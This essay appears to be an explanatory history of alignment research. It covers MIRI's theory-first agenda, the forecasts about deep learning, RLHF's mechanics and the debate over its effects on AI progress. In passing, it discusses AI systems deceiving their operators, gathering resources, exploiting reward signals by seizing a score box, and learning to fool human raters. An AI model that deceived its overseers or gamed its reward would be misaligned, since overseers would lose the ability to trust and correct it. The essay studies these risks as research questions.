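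Most reports of restrictions at DeepMind come from much later. Dex Hunter-Torricke helped the company with its public messaging in the years after ChatGPT, and *He Did PR for Zuckerberg, Musk and Google* presents him as now admitting that he told only half the story. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that in 2026 some of DeepMind's British researchers protested a contract clause that barred them from ever criticizing the company, which they feared could stop them from warning the public about AI. British law voids such terms where they would prevent protected whistleblowing, but one employee thought the clause would intimidate people anyway. Google said it had dropped the lifelong restriction for new staff, and an executive told employees the company wouldn't enforce it against people who left.

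DeepMind's staff did discuss the worst risks in public during these years. Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war, and she told Fortune (2026) that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". Shah told 80,000 Hours that he had colleagues who worried about existential risk, but that opinions at the company varied so widely that he had no good picture of its overall mood.

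None of this shows what DeepMind discouraged in 2017 or 2018. One of the published clauses came from an agreement signed in 2024 by Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who resigned in 2026 over Google's military work. Similar terms may have kept other former employees from describing the earlier years, but Ngo, who left DeepMind in 2020, has criticized its leaders by name.

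## Was the delay mistaken doctrine or honest uncertainty?

MIRI was already prioritizing theory when Christiano argued for prosaic alignment, and its stated reasons didn't depend on doubts about deep learning. During MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser, Nate Soares explained how it chose research problems. He wrote that MIRI didn't distinguish between types of AI software and made no strong claims about how quickly any of them would surpass people, so a forecast that neural networks would do so first wouldn't by itself have changed the plan.

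### The case for theory first

Soares began by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. From the answers, MIRI kept the problems that it could do useful mathematics on right away, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that people couldn't safely leave to a machine. Soares noted that many researchers were already building tools to look inside neural networks and studying why the networks performed so well. MIRI's criteria therefore gave it a reason to leave that work to others.

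Soares mainly argued that people need unusually high confidence in a superintelligent system before they start testing it in the real world, and that "trial and error alone won't cut it". His example was a 2002 experiment in which two researchers, Bird and Layzell, used a program that evolves circuit designs to find one that would produce a steady oscillating signal. One solution used no capacitors, which human engineers consider essential to an oscillator. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. The design would have been useless in a room without a computer, and tests in a simulation that left out radio waves would never have revealed the problem. Soares concluded that testing is essential, but that people must also understand how a search works and why it should find only acceptable solutions.

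The circuit is good evidence that designers overlook things, but weaker evidence that theory would help. Bird and Layzell could not have learned from a general theory of search that a computer in the room was giving off a usable signal, although such a theory might have led them to expect that the program would exploit anything it could.

Soares's second example, about goals, was somebody who has a computer the size of Jupiter and wants the universe to contain as much diamond as possible. People already knew in principle how to use that much computing power to make a program that earns a high score in any game. The program would consider every possible explanation of its score, up to some length, discard those that didn't match its observations, and choose the actions that the rest predicted would score best. It would never need to understand what any explanation was about. But if the score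 came from a box that the program could break open, its best plan would probably be to open the box and set the score to the maximum.

The diamond program would receive no score for making diamond, so it would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count how many are bonded in the right way. It would also have to keep finding them after it learned that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares said that nobody knew how to write such a program even with unlimited computing power, which meant that researchers were missing some of the basic ideas.

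Soares compared their position to that of Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move does. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by working through the tree of possible moves. No computer could finish that calculation, but understanding it let people write practical programs that approximated it, which they could not have done with only Poe's knowledge. Soares added that people predict technology badly but have often developed the theory behind it decades early, as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church did for computing.

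Critics of MIRI's mathematics had examples of their own. In one forum argument, a critic pointed out that people had known the basic mathematics of lift and drag for almost a century before anyone flew, but the Wright brothers still had to work out how to steer, which they did by watching birds. The critic thought machine learning was moving toward AGI through experiment in a similar way. Another participant replied that computer scientists often study imaginary machines with unlimited memory and learn things that help them write ordinary software. Both are right about their own examples, so the history of technology doesn't show whether alignment is a problem for theory or for experiment.

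Soares also claimed that MIRI's results would be useful however long AGI took to arrive. His chess example counts against this, because 46 years passed between Shannon's paper and Deep Blue, the program that beat the human world champion. If a theory of alignment took even half as long to become practical, it would come too late for an AGI built within 20 years. MIRI's plan could be right about what researchers needed to understand and still fail if deep learning advanced quickly.

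### Why MIRI doubted that anyone could align prosaic AGI

Jessica Taylor, lead author of MIRI's machine learning agenda, analyzed the dispute while it was going on. She described it as a choice between aligning "messy" AI, found by a search procedure such as gradient descent, and developing "principled" AI based on theories similar to probability theory. She used "MIRI's view" to mean the view of Yudkowsky, Soares and one other researcher. Soares confirmed that the intuitions she listed for them resembled some of his main ones.

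Taylor thought both sides shared the basic worries. They agreed that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal and would tend to gather resources and deceive its operators. They also agreed that pursuing a sensible-looking goal to the extreme usually turns out badly, and that fixing one such failure normally leaves the underlying problem in place.

They differed over what would make an AI trustworthy. MIRI's researchers believed that people can often clear up a confusion by working out what kind of reasoning produces it. Taylor gave the example of minimax, a method for playing games such as chess. The player assumes that the opponent will always choose the most damaging reply and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. A person who knows the method can explain why a program made a move by imagining reasoning the same way. MIRI hoped to find a similar idealized account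 of intelligence in general, so that people could explain an AI's actions.

A neural network provides no such explanation. If researchers train one to predict which unproved mathematical statements are true, it may become very accurate, but they still won't know how anyone ought to reason about such statements, because what the network has learned is hidden inside it. MIRI's researchers thought it was hard to imagine any other explanation that would justify calling a system aligned. This is a good reason to distrust a neural network that nobody understands, but a weaker reason to think that nobody could ever align one. The second conclusion depends partly on what a few people could imagine, and Christiano had objected to such conclusions for that reason.

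Taylor found all the intuitions on both sides at least somewhat compelling. She was somewhat optimistic about Christiano's plan to turn whatever AI methods worked into equally capable aligned versions, and pessimistic about the alternatives. But she thought that designing one good AI system might be much easier than finding a method that worked on every system people might build. She also thought the two research programs could help each other. Theorists might discover how a system could learn simple rules of reasoning that hold up in new situations, even if their method needed an impossible amount of computing power. Christiano's approach might then turn that method into an efficient neural network.

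Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He expected an AI that respected complicated human values to take more resources to design, maintain and secure than one with a simple goal, so he doubted it could keep up. He also doubted Christiano's claim that failure would be informative, because researchers could rule out only a tiny fraction of possible designs. In 2019 AI Impacts still described many of the disagreements between Christiano and MIRI as messy and imprecise.

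The intuitions Taylor attributed to MIRI did not include a belief that deep learning would fail to reach AGI. A MIRI staff member made a similar distinction some time after 2018, in reply to a forum commenter who suggested that MIRI had devoted about half of its research to machine learning to prepare for prosaic AGI. The staff member said that none of MIRI's major programs had focused on prosaic alignment. The machine learning agenda assumed that AGI might come from descendants of existing techniques and that working with those techniques could teach researchers something about alignment, but also that aligning the resulting system would take deep new insights into intelligence.

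On this reading, the five people MIRI assigned to the agenda in 2016 weren't working on prosaic alignment. But Christiano defined prosaic AGI by how people would build it, so somebody who needs new ideas to align such a system is still trying to align prosaic AGI. The staff member used the term to mean the belief that no new ideas are necessary, which is close to the confusion Ngo blames on Christiano's wording. Under either definition, MIRI had a program for the case in which deep learning succeeded, so it can't have ignored that possibility.

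### An outside assessment in 2017

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment of agent foundations in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it, but the results neither captured MIRI's views well nor persuaded the group. He settled on a simpler argument, that people should understand what they are doing before they build powerful AI, because they may be unable to intervene once it becomes powerful enough, designers without that understanding will make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes are likely to cause a catastrophe.

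Dewey accepted much of this, but he doubted that MIRI's theory would apply to the AI people actually built. He couldn't find a case in which a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. He gave a mature version of the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment work, and about a 10% chance once he allowed for other work. He was especially hopeful about training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano.

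Dewey also gave weight to other researchers' reactions. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers, and he thought a really promising theory would have won more strong supporters. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style and position outside universities might explain the lack of interest. He believed this had happened in philosophy, where few professionals had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was a significant advance. But most of the AI reviewers had described the papers accurately and thoughtfully, so he doubted that poor communication was the main reason for their verdict.

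Dewey still wanted the work to continue, because few others would do it if MIRI stopped and he thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether the theory would prove useful. Christiano reasoned similarly in 2016 that a reasonable chance of prosaic AGI, which he put at more than 10%, was enough to justify a serious effort. Someone who accepted both estimates would have had reason to support both kinds of research.

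According to Dewey, much of the chance that agent foundations would help came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like existing machine learning. If advanced AI arrived early, it was less likely to be so different. He was unsure how far MIRI disagreed with him on this point, and thought the deeper disagreement might be about whether any other kind of alignment research could work.

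In his reply to the assessment, Soares corrected a common impression of MIRI's position. He didn't expect AGI software to be free of bugs, and he didn't think developers needed to prove it safe before running it. If a careful team came to MIRI, he would expect it either to get stuck before reaching AGI or to build a clearly misaligned system and find no way to fix it in a reasonable time. He argued for theory because some early mistakes are very hard to correct afterward. He compared the danger to a small decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s about how to mark the end of a piece of text, which was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

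### How defenders explain the record

A defender of MIRI recently disputed the claim that it had set out to build transparent agents based on decision theory. On this account, its researchers were trying to become less confused about intelligence, and reliable agents were only an eventual goal. The defender compares them to a student who takes high school physics because of an interest in rockets, knowing that there is much more to learn before trying to build one. The defender had helped write a paper on ways such research might be useful, and only two of them involved building agents.

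The same defender says MIRI gave up because the work was very slow and everyone had been wrong about the basics. As language models developed, MIRI's researchers stopped believing that anyone could build a reliable alternative in time. They had already been unsure whether decision theory would lead to one, and they didn't know what would.

Statements from the time partly support this defense. In 2015 Soares wrote that the point of solving a problem in principle wasn't to run the resulting program, just as Deep Blue didn't calculate every possible game of chess. *What just happened?* mentions a 2018 dialogue by Yudkowsky in which his spokesman repeatedly tells people not to draw direct links between MIRI's research and its possible uses.

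The comparison with a physics student is less apt for the projects that MIRI began in 2017, which included a search for an alternative to gradient descent. In December 2020, Soares described the work he had been most excited about as an attempt to develop new and practical foundations for AI that people could align. After about three years of this work, he reported limited progress and said that senior staff had become more pessimistic about the approach. His report came nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, though OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a much larger language model than any before it, in May 2020. Slow progress and the success of language models could both have contributed to the pessimism, but Soares's report gives more support to slow progress.

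Some defenders of theory deny that it has failed. In the discussion of Ngo's criticisms of the field, one skeptic suggested that intelligence was probably too complicated for anything like the theories of physics. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. Another commenter added that only a few people had seriously tried to find such a theory, compared with the enormous effort put into deep learning. Christiano made the same kind of argument against MIRI when he said that a few failed attempts prove little. If that argument justifies continuing to look for a way to align neural networks, it also justifies continuing to look for a theory of intelligence.

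Others have partly changed their minds. A participant in a later argument about MIRI said that progress in language models favored Christiano in some of his debates with Yudkowsky, but that they would need to think harder to say which ones.

### Did MIRI still plan to build AGI in 2016?

Ngo goes further than the critics who say MIRI chose the wrong research. As he understands it, MIRI justified trying to build its own AGI, based on agent foundations, by claiming that prosaic AGI was probably impossible to align. If he is right, prosaic alignment competed with MIRI's project, whereas the two programs would have been compatible, at least in principle, if MIRI only wanted to provide theory for whoever built AGI.

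Ngo relies on Wei Dai's evidence, chiefly the plan from around 2013 and Taylor's remark about recruiting. Dai has since qualified this evidence, saying that by 2016 MIRI had mostly given up, or was giving up, its original goal of an AI that would act on humanity's considered wishes. It wanted a more limited AI that would carry out one decisive task, such as preventing anyone else from building a dangerous system. Dai didn't think this affected his main point.

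One commenter found the claim hard to reconcile with an interview in which Yudkowsky said "I did my crying in 2015". The commenter took this to mean that Yudkowsky had concluded by then that superintelligence would arrive before anyone knew how to align it. But people may keep trying a plan they think will almost certainly fail, so the remark doesn't show what MIRI was planning.

In another argument about MIRI's plans, a participant had an AI search service compile a history of the organization's strategy. The history is a poor authority, but it quotes informative MIRI documents. The mission statement MIRI adopted in early 2013 allowed it to build a smarter-than-human AI "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, who negotiated the wording with Yudkowsky, wrote that he hoped it wouldn't be necessary, though he had to remain open to the possibility. MIRI's November 2017 strategy called for a well-run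 project, with good security and a real understanding of its own system, to build an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed to end the immediate danger. MIRI didn't say that it had to build the AGI itself.

The researcher on the other side of that argument already accepted that MIRI had once planned to build an AI that would govern the future. They dated the plan to 2004, give or take three years, but didn't know when Yudkowsky and the others had changed their minds.

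This evidence shows that MIRI kept the option open in 2013 and wanted somebody to build a limited AGI in 2017, but not that MIRI was preparing to build one itself in 2016. The only evidence for that year is Taylor's remark, which Dai reported from memory. With about 13 researchers, MIRI could hardly have built an AGI, though it might have hoped to recruit people who could.

Dai's qualification makes the rivalry with prosaic alignment less clear than Ngo suggests. MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda aimed to make possible a system much like the limited AI Dai describes, so MIRI might have considered using something like deep learning even if it hoped to build AGI.

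### What informed people expected of deep learning

If people honestly doubted that deep learning would reach AGI, their estimates from the time ought to reflect that doubt. The forecasts below come from people who took AGI seriously, so they are weak evidence about the views of the machine learning field as a whole.

| Date | Forecaster | Expectation | Audience at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Christiano | More than a 10% chance of prosaic AGI | Public |
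| 2017 | MIRI's senior staff | AGI resembling existing machine learning is more likely than they had thought | Public |
| 2017 or 2018 | Amodei | AI will keep improving as people add computing power | Private |
| August 2019 | Shah | A 30–40% chance of AGI within 20 years through roughly current methods | Public |
| 2019 | Leike | AGI in about six years | DeepMind's safety team |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because Christiano set no deadline, Shah allowed 20 years and Leike named a likely date. None of these people dismissed deep learning. The public estimates were high enough to justify a good deal of work on prosaic alignment, but low enough that a reasonable person could expect AGI to come from another approach.

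Amodei's unreleased memo, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", was among the most confident statements of the case. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he wrote it in 2017, when OpenAI had just released GPT-1. GPT-1 came out in June 2018, so either the year or the detail about GPT-1 is wrong, and Ngo's date of around 2018 fits the release better. Amodei said the memo wasn't about language models in particular, since people were also working on robotics, on reasoning as a separate problem, and on systems that learned to play complicated games. The memo therefore doesn't show that he already knew which kind of neural network would succeed. He thought that Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", published in 2019, made basically the same argument.

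Ngo recalls that appreciation of deep learning's early successes spread faster than the belief that it would improve easily with scale. He thinks a paper Amodei released before leaving OpenAI, which measured how language models improve with size, did a lot to convince academic researchers that AGI was plausible. By then Christiano's post was several years old.

Even people excited about large models had doubts. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, published after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, the writer Gwern said that "most (including myself)" were surprised by how well it worked. GPT-3 was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network, and many people had expected diminishing returns from such an increase. Gwern had no reason to exaggerate this surprise, since the essay argues that scale would keep working. The essay is good evidence that informed people were still uncertain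 four years after OpenAI, DeepMind and others had made deep learning the center of AI research.

Leike's talk is the best evidence of how people reacted to a confident forecast. Ngo remembers that almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg sympathized with Leike's view, though the company was full of neural network experts and had little attachment to MIRI's theory. Ngo now says that Leike and Amodei were "directionally correct", because progress was faster than almost anyone had expected, but also "literally wrong", because they thought AGI would exist by 2026.

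Leike's date, six years after his talk, was 2025. If Shah's 30–40% chance of prosaic AGI within 20 years is spread evenly, it implies only a 9–12% chance by then. Colleagues who doubted Leike's date were right, and their doubts were reasonable when he gave the talk. But doubting his date alone did not justify ignoring prosaic AGI, because somebody who thought it was 20 years away would still have had reason to start work on aligning it.

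Ngo's account is also a recollection, and people are more likely to remember a bold forecast that turned out partly right than the many that turned out wrong. He doesn't list what Leike's other colleagues predicted.

### Which evidence separates them

In 2017 MIRI raised its estimate of deep learning's prospects and cut back its machine learning agenda. If doubt about deep learning had kept MIRI away from prosaic alignment, it should have moved toward that work as the doubt eased. This is the clearest evidence that a belief about alignment, rather than a forecast about AI, guided its decisions. Soares's 2018 objection that an AGI built on current principles would be too opaque to align also supports this.

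MIRI didn't necessarily hold that belief dogmatically. It had tried the machine learning agenda, judged the first results poor, and lost the people working on it. But it was more patient with its other work. It cut back the machine learning agenda in the year after announcing it, while it pursued its alternative foundations for AI for about three years before its leaders reported that they had become pessimistic. The departures may explain part of this difference, and so may the researchers' prior conviction that only a new kind of AI could be made safe.

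Such a conviction could affect people outside MIRI, according to a researcher who mentored newcomers to alignment. Three of those newcomers had to be persuaded that they didn't need very advanced mathematics to contribute. The researcher also thinks that MIRI's contempt for experimental work had repelled outsiders for years, and that anyone who discussed alignment with machine learning researchers had to make clear that they didn't share it. Doubt about whether deep learning would reach AGI wouldn't produce these effects. But we can't tell from one mentor's experience how many people MIRI's attitude kept away, and those people might not have chosen to work on AGI anyway.

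The evidence suggests that uncertainty caused the delay at DeepMind. Leike's colleagues weren't committed to agent foundations, and many had strong scientific opinions about what AGI would require. The forecast they doubted turned out to be wrong about the date. Their doubt can explain why few of them planned for an AGI built mainly by scaling up existing methods, but not why MIRI's researchers, who took that possibility seriously, chose other work.

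Other evidence fits both explanations. Few researchers worked on prosaic alignment in 2017, as one would expect if people thought deep learning would fall short or if they thought nobody could align the result. Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI also fit both, since Dewey could support theory while doubting that it would apply. Shah's choices fit neither well. He gave deep learning a substantial chance of reaching AGI and had no commitment to agent foundations, but he still couldn't see useful work to do.

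Deep learning's rapid progress also doesn't by itself show that MIRI's position was a mistake. MIRI's central claim was that nobody could align a prosaic AGI without understanding intelligence much better, and nobody has yet aligned an AGI of any kind. There is much stronger evidence against its hope that a theory would be ready in time. Soares said in 2015 that the theory would be useful however long AGI took, but by the end of 2020 he was telling supporters that MIRI was regrouping and looking for a plan that might still work.

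## Does the history of RLHF weaken the advocates' account?

The history of RLHF casts more doubt on the advocates' view of what their work achieved than on their explanations of why so few people joined them at first. The advocates say alignment researchers were slow to take up a good idea. Critics reply that the researchers who did take it up mainly made AI more useful, which brought more money and people into building it. If the critics are right, the slow start did less harm than the advocates suppose. But the critics mostly don't dispute the advocates' reasons for the delay, and the debate over RLHF has brought out another, concerning the cost of human feedback.

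### How the method works

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has only learned to continue text, so a request to summarize a letter might produce a second letter. Developers then train it to follow instructions in four steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of requests, and the developers train the model to imitate them. This is supervised learning.
2. The model writes several answers to each of a new set of requests, and people choose the ones they prefer.
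3. The developers train a second network, called the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives every answer a score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher scores.

The reward model saves human effort because reinforcement learning needs scores for far more answers than people can read. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). With scores of 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If a person chooses B, training moves the two scores closer together.

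In RLHF, the reward model's scores only estimate what people like. If raters slightly prefer longer summaries, a model trained too hard on the scores may write very long ones that nobody wants. Raters can also be wrong, because a bad answer may look good. Scalable oversight was meant to address this second problem by giving raters AI help on tasks they couldn't judge alone.

### From simple tasks to ChatGPT

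In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano described his part in this history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He had first written about RLHF in 2015. When he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered testing it with feedback generated by a program, to see whether a system could learn from a practical amount of it. Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from people would be more convincing. The first project, published that year, worked surprisingly well, though its systems learned only simple behaviors in toy environments.

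Christiano thought language models were the most important place to study alignment. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, one of the main people behind GPT-1, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. He hoped to finish an RLHF project on language models in the first half of 2018 and an early version of iterated amplification around the end of that year. Both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined in mid-2017, wanted to begin with RLHF and then add debate. He started a larger team in 2018, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

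After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, which wrote a follow-up paper on summarizing text. He thought the paper made the method ready for OpenAI to use in products. Some of the team began that work, which Ryan Lowe eventually led, and it became InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Others studied simple tasks in which people needed AI systems to handle parts of the work, which was closer to Christiano's original proposal. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike took over.

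ChatGPT also descended from WebGPT, a project that let a language model search the internet. John Schulman, a co-author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", was working on it when Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?*, Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that it counted as alignment research, roughly because a model would be more honest if it could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Someone who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling the people involved that this was obviously a bad argument. Another researcher from that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", since WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the RLHF.

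The first RLHF project came within about a year of Christiano's 2016 post. People at OpenAI took up this part of the approach almost at once.

### Christiano's defence

Christiano says he worked on RLHF to make it possible to study harder problems. He recalls that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical, and so had no interest in the difficulties that would appear if it worked. He adds that a lot of earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed an unaffordable number of human judgments.

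This is a direct explanation of why alignment researchers neglected his approach, and it differs from the main objections he described in 2018, which concerned deep learning's prospects, the chance of aligning it and the value of planning so far ahead. He gave it five years later, in a post defending the project that had proved the doubters wrong. It has some support from the time, since "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated the cost of asking people for feedback as an open problem in 2016. Researchers did worry about that cost, but the only evidence that the worry kept alignment researchers away is Christiano's word.

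Christiano argues that researchers should implement basic solutions before they work on more difficult ones. Somebody who wants to study a speculative flaw in RLHF will persuade few people if nobody has built an RLHF system or seen the flaw. The more ambitious proposals also need the same machinery. In debate, and in Leike's recursive reward modeling, where trained AI assistants help people evaluate the next system, a model still has to learn from judgments that are expensive to collect. Christiano also thought practical experience would correct theoretical judgments. Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated to work, but some of them were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

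In response to the charge that RLHF sped up AI, Christiano said that it wasn't very important to AI companies' revenue in early 2023. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

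He also thought that avoiding RLHF would make later progress more sudden. People would underestimate what AI could do until the gap became obvious, and investment would then jump. He preferred that training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a field that already spends heavily has less room to scale up quickly. He expected most of the valuable safety work to happen when researchers had systems close to being dangerous, so he cared more about having time then than earlier.

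Christiano wanted researchers to show that each RLHF project addressed an important failure, and he didn't claim that all work on RLHF counted as alignment research. He accepted that most of the benefits he claimed would disappear if the whole approach of training AI on people's evaluations couldn't work, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it couldn't. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible that a system trained this way would learn to deceive people, but couldn't justify 90% confidence rather than 50%.

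### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered in the comments that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought people were reacting to a free and convenient product that talked to them directly, and to progress since GPT-3 that they hadn't noticed. Their estimates of the effect differed less in money than in time.

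| Question | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF? | Little, since supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect | At least half |
| How much did ChatGPT add to AI investment in 2023? | Accepts $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, or 2–5% | $10 billion, much of it aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending |
| How much sooner will powerful AI arrive because of ChatGPT? | One to four weeks | Eight to sixteen weeks |
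| Would others have used RLHF anyway? | Yes, or something equally good | Doubtful |

By Habryka's figures, RLHF accounts for at least four to eight weeks of the effect. Christiano's estimate of a few days isn't directly comparable because it covers only his own contribution and takes into account that others would have done the work later.

Christiano's main evidence was a comparison between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Only the second had gone through the full RLHF process, and in the comparisons he had seen, it was better by a real but modest amount. According to another participant, however, OpenAI had trained the first model to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated most highly, so both models had learned from human ratings. The comparison suggests that the reinforcement learning step added little, but it doesn't show how a model trained without those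 ratings would have done.

Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine in early 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. He thought it showed the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. But his argument assumed that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF, which was a guess by Gwern. One commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not, so Microsoft may have trained it badly. Habryka found this plausible but remained skeptical. Another commenter suggested that RLHF might improve good answers only a little but do much more to prevent bad ones. If so, Christiano could be right about average quality while Habryka was right about what a company needs before it releases a chatbot.

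Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought Schulman's interest in reinforcement learning would have led him to RLHF or something as good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF teams at organizations unconnected with Christiano's, and didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. Sparrow, DeepMind's early RLHF chatbot, doesn't meet that standard either, since Irving led its development. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he hadn't expected RLHF to work because "just using RL seemed too easy". His remark supports Habryka's view that the method wasn't obvious to everyone, but it is weaker evidence of how long DeepMind would have taken to find it without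 Irving.

Christiano himself thought the most convincing argument that work on RLHF had little value was that the methods meant to follow it didn't work very well with GPT-3. Researchers could have left RLHF to others and worked on ideas that suited smaller models in the meantime. He had expected debate and similar methods to become interesting with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. He also thought critics had a better case against safety-minded people helping to train large language models than against RLHF.

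### The next step

Ngo agrees with Habryka, but he objects more to what happened after RLHF. Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified it as a first step toward scalable oversight, and Ngo writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither went very far. Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI systems, which first replaced people as a source of feedback and later wrote tests for other models and searched those models for faults. Ngo doubts that Anthropic can now reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it.

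Whether the next step ever came depends partly on what counts as one. Christiano had always intended people to use AI helpers, so AI assistance doesn't by itself show that Anthropic abandoned the idea. Ngo objects that nobody designed a method that lets people verify the result. He also thinks the engineering stopped following the theory. Christiano's case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the papers added RLHF to get better performance. Ngo thinks a far-sighted person interested only in making AI more capable would have done very little in them differently.

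In the comments, Ngo describes how this could happen without anyone planning it. Christiano's early theory was aimed at the hard parts of alignment. RLHF was meant to make more of that research possible, and Amodei's larger language models were meant to help with work such as RLHF. People could defend each stage by pointing to the one before it, even if nobody got back to the hard parts. Ngo thinks the alignment community was too averse to conflict to point this out.

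Ngo's main evidence that RLHF mattered commercially is a result OpenAI reported when it introduced InstructGPT. People comparing answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had already received supervised fine-tuning, but the sentence he quotes from OpenAI mentions only a GPT-3 model.

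If Ngo's bracket is correct, RLHF did better than the kind of training Christiano called nearly as good, even though the RLHF model was far smaller. If OpenAI instead used the original GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, the result shows that learning from people's examples and preferences helped a great deal. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RLHF rather than supervised training, so Christiano's claim could still be true.

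Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, raised another problem. She thought the model had probably learned its raters' tastes too closely, which would exaggerate its lead when similar raters judged it. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, because a factor of more than 100 left plenty of room for error. When a reader pressed him, he agreed that the problem might greatly reduce the figure. He then stressed the narrower claim that Christiano should have discussed the result in his retrospective and explained why if he thought it was misleading.

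Ngo also complains that the original version of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* didn't mention ChatGPT. That was a serious omission from a post about the effects of RLHF published so soon after ChatGPT's launch. Christiano wasn't avoiding the question, though, since he discussed ChatGPT at length in the comments once Habryka raised it.

### Marks's reply and Yudkowsky's praise

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, told Ngo that he would have made the same choices as Christiano. If those choices had made things worse, he said, he ought to reconsider his own career. He wasn't convinced that they had, because Ngo had listed the ways alignment work made AI more profitable without carefully weighing them against the benefits.

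Marks thought some acceleration was unavoidable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and fixing them makes the products better. He also thought the situation in 2026 could have been worse. AI systems could have caused much more havoc, lacked a readable record of their reasoning, or been nearly useless for tasks whose results are hard to check. He believed that building AI from language models had probably helped avoid all of these outcomes.

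Marks defended RLHF as the right first step. If researchers tried debate without testing RLHF first, and debate seemed to work, they couldn't tell whether the arguments had helped or whether the system had just benefited from human ratings. But he thought the arguments in Christiano's retrospective about sudden later progress looked bad or half-baked in hindsight, and that Ngo had made a good point against them. Ngo had observed that many safety researchers now expect AI to improve its own software very quickly without more hardware. If that happens, slower growth in hardware won't keep progress gradual. Another commenter replied that having less hardware would still slow such a burst.

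Ngo accepted that many things had gone better than people expected, but attributed most of that to luck. He didn't try to weigh the harms and benefits, because he thinks nobody can reliably judge what would have happened otherwise and that people who try will favor their own work. This warning is reasonable, but it also limits his own case. He can show that the arguments for RLHF were convenient for the people making them, but that doesn't establish that the work did more harm than good.

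Another participant then told Ngo that Yudkowsky had very much liked the RLHF paper. The claim was then corrected. Yudkowsky had praised the later paper on summarization, particularly for recognizing that the method breaks down when training pushes too hard against the reward model, and for measuring how far one could go. Those concerns are close to mild optimization, one of the eight topics on MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda, so he wasn't necessarily endorsing RLHF as a whole. Ngo still called the information surprising and useful, and said it might move him a bit from thinking that the work had gone badly in a predictable way toward thinking "it was a reasonable bet at the time".

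### What they are in a position to know

Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Christiano was defending several years of his own research, Marks was defending work like what he does in his current job, and Habryka had been arguing against RLHF for about two years before ChatGPT's success seemed to prove him right. Ngo regrets much of his conduct at OpenAI and now favors agent foundations.

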